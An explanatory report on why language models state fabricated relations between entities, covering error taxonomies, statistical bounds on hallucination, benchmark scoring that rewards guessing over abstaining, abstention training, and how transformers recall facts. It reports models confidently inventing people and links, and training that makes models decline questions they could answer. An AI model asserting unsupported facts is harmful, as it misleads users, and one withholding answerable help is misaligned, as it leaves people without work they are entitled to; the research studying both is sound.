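# Fabricated relations in generative models: why they arise, how they can be checked, and whether grounding reduces them

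## What is a fabricated relation?

A fabricated relation is a link between things that a generative model presents as fact, although the link is false or nothing available to the model supports it. A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and then produces new text, images or other material. Much of this material consists of links between things, such as which person runs a company or which drug treats a disease.

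In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?", and it answered "Golan Vekstein". They had made the company up, so the model should have declined to answer. But the name fits the question and comes with no hint of doubt, just as a true answer would, so a reader who had never heard of Dalete Systems would have little reason to suspect it.

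### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. If x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer y, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each step:

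p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that a token follows the text before it, and none measures whether the resulting sentence is true. Lu and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable token, so each token in "Golan Vekstein" was the most probable one at its step, not an unlucky random draw.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and the result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai,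 Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as an approximation to the distribution of language in that corpus. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or to indicate that it cannot.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, for instance through example conversations and feedback on its answers. Developers often use this stage to reduce false statements. One way is to train the model for abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). All four models in Lu and colleagues' main experiment had gone through post-training.

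A model stores what it retains from all this in its weights. It has no company register in which a lookup for Dalete Systems would return no result.

### Facts as triples

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Glenn Gould, played, piano). The subject and object are usually entities, meaning anything that can be named, such as a person, place, firm, paper, drug, gene or item in a picture. The object can also be a value such as a date. Written as a triple, the answer about the made-up firm is (Dalete Systems, has as chief executive, Golan Vekstein).

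The notation is useful because it shows where a statement went wrong. One or both entities may not exist, or both may exist but the relation between them may not hold.

### What counts as a hallucination

Fabricated relations are one kind of hallucination, the usual term for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Kalai and colleagues point out that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience, and some researchers prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication". Researchers also disagree about what a statement should be checked against, which is a more practical problem. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through document summarization, to its current loose use for almost any fluent falsehood.

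Summarization gives the clearest cases, because a summary can be compared with its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people inspect one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by four automatic systems and some by the BBC's own journalists. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary included the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but not that he had held it. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that the summary misrepresents material in the source. Another system produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article, so this is an extrinsic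 hallucination, which adds material the source does not contain.

An addition can happen to be true. A third system placed the election in 2016, which was correct although the article never gave the year. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in these early systems were wrong.

Chatbots complicate this, since a user's question often comes with no source text at all. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input and redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. Correctness about the world then becomes a separate property, factuality. Their examples show the two coming apart in both directions:

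- A model with training data up to September 2023 states, late in 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because the Paris Games had since taken place. It agrees with everything the model learned, so it is not a hallucination.
- A user supplies a document with a deliberately false location for the 2024 Games and asks where, according to the document, they took place. "Paris" is true of the world and contradicts the document, so it is a hallucination.

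The measures diverge further when models decline to answer. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models thousands of short questions based on Wikipedia pages. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of them and was wrong in 27% of the answers it gave. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined only 4% and was wrong in 45% of its answers. Llama therefore hallucinated less when it answered, but GPT-4o answered more of all the questions correctly, 53% against 32%. The "more accurate" model on a test may not be the one that "hallucinates less".

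The definition by training data is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can rarely inspect what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues assume that the training data included Wikipedia and take their reference answers from there, which in practice comes close to checking against the world.

Liu and colleagues try to cover all these uses with one scheme. Whoever evaluates a model must state which reference counts as true, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in the output is then labeled true, false or unknown. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. That reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference, but correct if the real world is. The scheme clears up much confusion, but it counts only false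 claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones. That seems too narrow for fabricated relations. If a model says without evidence that a stranger works for a particular employer, it misinforms the reader about how much is known, even if no record exists to refute the claim.

### Six types of error, and an undercount

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) define hallucinations as factual errors or unverified statements, judged against documents from the web, so their definition does include unsupported statements. They annotated about 1,000 responses to questions that called for factual knowledge, taken from a March 2023 version of ChatGPT and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, released the same year. At least one hallucination appeared in 60% of ChatGPT's responses, 70% of the smaller Llama's and 65% of the larger one's. Mishra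 and colleagues sorted the errors into six types and illustrated each with the footballer Lionel Messi. The percentages below are shares of the errors found, not of the responses.

| Type | What is wrong | Example | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong item; replacing it repairs the sentence | Messi's birthday given as June 12 (it is June 24) | 43% | 49% | 56% |
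| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Sentence | The whole statement contradicts the evidence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| Invented | Something in the statement does not exist | Messi's "famous airplane kick" | 14% | 17% | 10% |
| Subjective | An opinion that lacks universal validity | Messi is the best player in the world | 10% | 9% | 6% |
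| Unverifiable | A factual claim that no evidence supports or contradicts | Messi likes singing for his family | 10% | 6% | 6% |

Relations look like a minor problem, at 3 to 5% of errors, because the definition is narrow and almost grammatical: an error counts as a relation error only if the linking words are wrong. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reuses these error types. Its example of an entity error is "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", because replacing "Berlin" with "Paris" repairs the sentence. Its example of a relation error is "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama". Written as triples, however, both are false links: (Eiffel Tower, is in, Berlin) and (Barack Obama, wife of, Michelle Obama).

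The same thing happens in *HalluVerse25*, a later test set for which Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had a model insert errors into true biographical sentences. One sentence correctly identified the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party. The altered version made him the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan and received the label "entity", although it misstates who founded which party. The label "relation" went to a sentence that said the tide of war turned "with" Japan instead of "against" it.

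Entity and relation errors together make up 47% of the errors from ChatGPT, 52% from the smaller Llama and 59% from the larger. These sums are only a rough guide to the number of false links between entities, because they include wrong dates, such as Messi's birthday, and leave out false links inside the "sentence" and "invented" types, such as the denial that Messi was ever captain. Still, 3 to 5% is clearly too low a figure for how often models link things wrongly. From here on, this report therefore uses "fabricated relation" broadly, to mean any triple that a model states as fact and that is false or unsupported, whichever part is at fault.

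The six types are also hard to tell apart. The two trained annotators who read each response agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60% of the time on its exact type. In *PFME*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticize the scheme as subjective and lacking standard criteria, especially for the invented, subjective and unverifiable types. They first separate statements that evidence contradicts from those it doesn't settle, and they put inventions in the second group. Mishra and colleagues use "invented" only for things that can be verified not to exist. The disagreement is about how much a failed search proves. It is fairly strong evidence against a signature kick attributed to a well-documented footballer, but much weaker evidence against the existence of an obscure firm.

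Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) used finer categories in a newer collection, *HalluTruthQA-4K*. They annotated 4,000 answers from Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a model built mainly for Arabic, and marked 2,419 wrong passages. Of these, 59% were wrong facts, 27% were poorly grounded, such as unsupported claims and statements credited to the wrong source, and 11% were outright inventions. These labels obscure false links too. When the model named Sétif in Algeria as the Arab Capital of Culture for 2024, a title that belonged to Tripoli in Lebanon, the annotators recorded a date error.

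The collection covers a single model, and its categories do not match those of Mishra and colleagues, but invention accounts for well under a fifth of the errors in both. Most of the questions in both are about things that exist, and such questions leave less room for invention than one about Dalete Systems.

### Three cases to keep apart

The broad sense puts quite different failures under one name, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

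A model can fabricate a relation by inventing one of the entities in it. When Lu and colleagues asked a model for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, it answered "Salomon Menuhin". The relation was a sensible one to fill in, since Menuhin did have a father, but no publicly known person has that name.

A fabricated relation can be a false link between real entities. For example, when asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a fitting that attaches a flash to a camera, a model answered "Nike". A search for either name would find genuine material, so someone who checked only that the fitting and the company exist would miss the error.

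A fabricated relation can be a link that cannot be checked. The standard example is the claim that Messi is fond of singing to his family. Deng and colleagues give another, that the novelist Italo Calvino liked a small pudding after dinner. Either claim might be true, but a model is wrong to state it as fact without evidence.

One answer can combine several of these. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's model answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", written at Harvard in 2005. Kalai and Harvard are both real, but the link between them is false. The title is also invented, so correcting the university alone would not make the answer true.

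### Grounding

The usual remedy is grounding, which means tying what a model states to something outside its weights. It comes in three main forms:

- **Documents.** In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches texts that bear on the question and gives them to the model before it answers.
- **Knowledge graphs.** These are databases of triples, with entities as points and relations as labelled links between them; Wikidata is a large public one.
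- **Images.** A model that accepts pictures can describe what is in front of it, so that a statement such as "the cup is on the table" has something to answer to.

Grounding also changes the standard researchers use to judge an answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use responses that people had labelled by comparing them with supplied passages, so a true statement counts as hallucinated if the passage does not support it. If hallucination falls after someone adds documents, the model may therefore be agreeing more closely with those documents. Whether its statements are also truer depends on what the documents contain.

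## Why does training lead models to state relations they have no evidence for?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which it can do well while being a poor source of facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone's autocomplete is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", even if the sentence is false. But if a program writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, dish, place and day never occurred. A base model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to generate it. If such sentences make up a certain share of real text, an accurate predictor will generate them at roughly the same rate, and it must fill in the names whether or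 not it has evidence for them.

Kalai and Vempala used this to derive a minimum rate at which a base model must produce falsehoods. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that the facts never change, so bad data cannot be the cause of these falsehoods. Their result covers what they call arbitrary facts, such as who ate what or when somebody was born. No rule determines these facts, so a model must guess any that were not in its training text. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong.

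### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The size of the problem depends on how many arbitrary facts the training text omits. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of gap, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The number of species seen only once indicates how many others are so rare that the birdwatcher has missed them.

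Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to facts. In its simplest form, their bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of possible false ones. When the corpus is large and the kind of fact has very many false alternatives, the last two terms are tiny, which leaves MF minus miscalibration.

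Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a generative model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur, on average, at that same rate in real text.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues generalised this in 2025 to cover questions, abstention and other kinds of error. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their idea is to compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. Given a plausible statement, is it valid or not? A model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, be able to answer that question, so difficulty in judging carries over to writing. The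 bound is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones; |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid texts, and p̂ is the model's approximation to it.
- err is p̂(E), the probability that a text from the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the rate of wrong verdicts on an "Is it valid?" test. Half the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, which accepts a text x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it.
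- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the judge accepts. It is the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that falls in T, and so a weak measure of miscalibration.

The proof covers the two ways the judge can be wrong. One is to accept a false text. Each false text has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but if the judge accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each wrong acceptance therefore adds more than twice the text's test weight to the model's error rate.

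Suppose instead that the judge rejects true texts. These make up some share of real text, and in a calibrated model's output, texts to which the model assigns low probability make up the same share, to within δ. Only a little of that share can be true, because there are at most |V| true texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false. Since valid texts make up only half the test, the rejected texts' share of real text is twice their share of the test, which again gives the factor of two.

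### A worked example with birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues put the bound in terms of the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability.

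Suppose there are 1,000 people and a training text with 1,000 birthday statements. Two hundred people appear in one statement each. A hundred better-known people appear in eight statements each, which accounts for the other 800. The text never gives the birthdays of the remaining 700 people. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

The judge can recognise the true dates of the 300 people in the text. It has no evidence about the other 700, so it does about as well as it can by rejecting every date given for them, which makes it wrong only about the true ones. True statements make up half the test, and by Turing's estimate about a fifth of them concern people missing from the text, so the judge is wrong on about 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the items. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 20% for the birthdays that the model writes.

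The corrections matter little in a large corpus. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know", which lowers the bound by 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The term with N allows for chance. With only 1,000 statements it is 2.4, larger than all the other terms, so at this size the example illustrates the reasoning but guarantees no minimum. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the term shrinks to 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, less δ.

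The 20% refers to errors about the 700 people whom the text leaves out. A model could memorise the birthdays of the 200 who appear once, and their number only indicates how often the missing 700 would come up. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to the minimum by memorising every date in the text and picking a date at random for everybody else.

Many relations resemble birthdays. A company has one chief executive but many plausible names for that person, so |V|/|E| is close to zero and a blind guess almost never succeeds. The bound is low for relations with a learnable pattern because the judge makes few mistakes about them. For example, two people's birth dates determine which of them is older. Country capitals follow no such pattern, but the training text repeats them so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

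### How far the argument reaches

The argument depends heavily on the calibration term, which Kalai and colleagues argue pretraining keeps small. If the model gave the texts in T less total probability than they have in real text, raising all their probabilities by a common factor and shrinking the rest would improve its predictions, which is what training optimizes for. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and the match became worse after post-training. However, choosing among four letters is very different from writing free text.

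A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites a random training document, but both predict text badly. In the birthday example, the reciting model outputs only statements it has seen, which cover about 80% of real birthday statements. Its δ is therefore about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and reduces the bound to roughly zero. So the claim that models "must hallucinate" applies to base models that predict well. Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, and point out that a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator could answer what those cover and abstain on everything else.

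Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem at this stage, because the theorem already allows for such responses. A calibrated model produces them as often as they appear in the text, and it still gives an answer where the text would have contained one.

*Innovation* (2026) sets out two further assumptions in the original proof: truths are rare among plausible statements, and the model has no reliable signal that separates unseen truths from falsehoods. The second assumption is only approximately right for real relations. For example, a person's first name is weak evidence of the decade in which they were born. Such clues should lower the error rate below what the singleton rate suggests, though probably not by much for most relations.

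The singleton rate fails to explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala observed that authors and institutions advertise publications, so most titles should appear several times, on CVs, on institutional pages and in indexes. By their own theory, there is then no statistical need to make titles up, yet models are notorious for doing so. This doesn't contradict their result, which is a lower bound on error and permits any amount above it.

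Kalai and colleagues attribute fabricated titles to poor models, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. Kalai and Vempala also suggest limited capacity, since the weights must encode much else besides titles. They add that developers work to remove duplicates from training text, which would make some repeated facts appear only once. Users' questions may contribute too. The theorem with prompts assumes that these questions resemble the training text, but a user may ask for a paper supporting a claim that no paper supports, and that request has no true answer. None of these explanations comes with an estimate of the size of its effect.

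### An experimental test

Outsiders cannot count the facts that appear only once in commercial training corpora, because the corpora are too large and too secret. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built small models on data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 draws from a set of film facts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year). As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The 50% figure is compatible with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Bigram models can only recombine names from their training data, so all the false statements were wrong links between real entities.

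Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with a birth date, hometown, college and employer. Models again produced fewer falsehoods when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. The smaller T5's hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

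With GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. Miscalibration evidently allows a model to state fewer falsehoods but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites Miao and Kearns's work as showing what Kalai and Vempala predicted. The direction of the effect does match the prediction, but its size varied a good deal with the model and the data, and Miao and Kearns chose not to estimate a general coefficient. Nobody has shown how much of a current chatbot's error rate comes from singletons.

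### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain wherever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess at a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

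Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores 0, then an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is above 0 only when q is above L/(1 + L).

| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, 30% likely to be right | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
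| Answer, 80% likely to be right | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

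The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per hundred questions compared with −56 for o4-mini, although a model that never answered would score zero and rank above both.

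This shows that the usual tests reward guessing, but not that they caused any particular model to guess, since developers rarely disclose what they optimise for. Training experiments, in which researchers set the reward themselves, give more direct evidence.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one version, a correct answer scored +1 and anything else, including an abstention, scored −1, so training did not favor abstaining over giving a false answer. After this training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, working without any documents, abstained on under 1% of questions, down from about 16%. Its correct answers rose from 22.7% to 28.6%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 61.4% to 70.6%.

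### Changing the tests

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors in the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question could include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, because a wrong answer loses one point. Some human exams already work this way, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

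They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple safeguard in which each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who went by accuracy would have dropped it. When the question included the rubric, every model scored higher with the safeguard than without it, at every penalty.

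Part of that result comes from the design, because when the rubric set no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something, so a model may do well on tests that state one and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Their three categories are also crude. "Probably in autumn" fits none of them well, and they don't separate a wrong lift capacity from a wrong acronym, though the first is more dangerous. Stating the penalty at least lets one model do well whatever the penalty is, while a hidden penalty favours models that happen to have the right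 degree of caution for it.

### Training models to abstain

Wei and colleagues also trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The figures below are averages over four question-answering benchmarks, which the models answered without supplied documents.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
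| with right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| with three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| with right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| with three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the three-way reward, Qwen gave 10 fewer correct answers and 58 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than with the right-or-wrong reward. Llama gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. Of the questions that Qwen answered, it got 27% right before training and 59% after, so it withheld mainly answers that would have been wrong. On MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, Qwen abstained on 91% of the questions, and its correct answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

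*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for the newer Qwen3-8B, which was trained with a reward based on checking its output against retrieved documents. After training, the model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

Other attempts were less successful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model declined 41% of the questions. The same reward led IBM's smaller Granite model to decline every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the untrained model so rarely said "I don't know" that training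 had almost nothing to reinforce.

A known risk of scoring abstentions above errors is that the model learns to abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) traces this to early training. When a model's sample of answers to a question contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions always score higher. If most samples look like that, the model learns to abstain before it has found the answers it could get right. Once every answer in a sample is an abstention, they all score the same and the model can't learn from comparing them. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error), and their model did not end up abstaining on everything. The risk must therefore depend on more than the reward, perhaps on how often the model is right at the start of training.

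Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why an error penalty that works for a rational test-taker can fail in training. A rational test-taker decides whether to answer each question separately, but training adjusts weights that many questions share. If answering loses points on average, the model therefore also becomes less likely to answer questions it can solve. Developers normally add a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. But as the probability of answering approaches zero, the effect of that term shrinks by the same factor as the reward signal, and neither gets the model answering again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

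In their experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the model stop answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. Their proof covers simplified models, not ordinary language models, so it explains how a collapse can happen but does not predict when one will. Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and it is rewarded for being correct and for stating a confidence that matches its success rate. The software withholds answers below a chosen confidence only once people are using the model. In their tests, this increased the number of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration.

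## What happens inside a model when it invents a fact about something unknown?

Training explains why a model tends to answer, but not how it comes up with a particular name for the head of a firm that doesn't exist. Researchers study this by examining the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing the first word of its reply. Much of the work began with facts that models get right, because researchers know what to look for when the answer is correct.

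### How a model recalls a fact it has learned

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, using several units called heads that work in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that changes each token's hidden state separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

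hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The model computes its next word from the hidden state at the last position in the text. Anything it has stored about the subject of a question must therefore reach that position to affect the answer.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and GPT-J, with 6 billion, recall facts. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (followed by "Apple"), and found that recall happened in three steps.

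In the first step, the early MLPs enrich the hidden state of the subject's last token with associated information. Geva and colleagues translated these hidden states into words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia text about it. Switching off ten early MLPs in a row cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention in the same layers.

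In the second step, attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position. In the third, attention heads in the upper layers use this information to extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject and bring it to the last position. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention a few layers at a time. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation's words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%.

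The extraction is highly selective. In the subject's hidden state, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among about 50,000 tokens, and the attention step moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in 68% of GPT-2's prompts, so it is the main route but not the only one.

They studied only correct answers, but it is clear from the architecture that an unknown subject does not stop the process. The tokens of "Dalete Systems" get hidden states like any others, the relation reaches the last position as usual, and the attention heads extract whatever information is there. The outcome depends on how the later layers process that information.

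### Relations that work like a formula

Lu and colleagues, who made up Dalete Systems, think the outcome depends partly on the relation. They started from an earlier finding that, for some relations, a single formula turns the hidden state of any subject into roughly that of its object:

ô = W s + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state and ô is the prediction for the object's hidden state, o. W is a grid of numbers that stretches and mixes the entries of s, and b is a list of numbers added to the result. This formula is called an affine map. W and b are the same for every subject of a given relation.

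To measure how well such a map works, Lu and colleagues collected real triples for each relation. They took the subject's hidden state from a middle layer and the object's from a late one. They fitted W and b on three quarters of the triples by minimising the squared distance between ô and o, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers in W small. The penalty is necessary because a relation has far fewer triples than W has numbers to fit. On the remaining quarter, they calculated

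Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Δcos therefore measures how much closer the map's output is to the right object than the unchanged subject is. Lu and colleagues use it to score relational linearity. The relation between a star and its constellation scores 0.92, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62.

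A map that fits every known subject will also return an output for a made-up one, because it is a formula that can be applied to any input. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the map from a star to its constellation added 4 to the first and halved the second. A real star at (2, 6) would go to (6, 3), and the model would name the constellation nearest that point. A made-up star at (1, 5) would go to (5, 2.5), which also has a nearest constellation. Nothing in the output would show that the second star was made up.

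The map fits poorly for chief executives, and the right name depends more on what the model learned about the particular company. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that a model is more likely to decline to answer when it can't easily produce a candidate.

### Questions about things that do not exist

They tested this with SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. They built the subjects, such as a star called Bolo-03459 and a landmark called Tedoso Hall, from lists of name parts. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five subjects, all superheroes such as "Captain Lake". Since no right answer exists, any specific answer counts as a hallucination, even a hedged one.

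All four models tended to hallucinate more on more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear association. For example, when asked for the constellation of Bolo-03459, a model answered "Scorpius", and when asked for the country of Tedoso Hall, it answered "United States". The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 relations for each model. For Google's Gemma, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The correlations stayed positive when Lu and colleagues left out any single relation. Models can also invent an answer when a relation has low linearity, as in the "Golan Vekstein" example.

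Linearity also predicted what kind of falsehood a model produced about real subjects. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 answers that did not match the recorded fact and had another model use web searches to judge whether each named a real thing of the right kind. About 81% did, and the share was higher for more linear relations (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For example, the relation between product and maker scores 0.92, and one false answer for it named Nike, a real company, as the maker of a flash fitting. The relation between person and father scores 0.69, and one false answer there was "Salomon Menuhin", an invented person. The way a model represents a relation internally may therefore affect whether it links real things wrongly or makes something up.

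### The rival explanation

All of this evidence is correlational, and the small number of common answers for some relations could explain much of it. There are 88 constellations and about 200 countries, so a model can guess "United States" for any landmark without computing anything from its name, and it will rarely invent a country. It is also easier to fit a formula to a relation if most of its objects are alike. A short list of likely answers could produce both the high linearity and the hallucinations.

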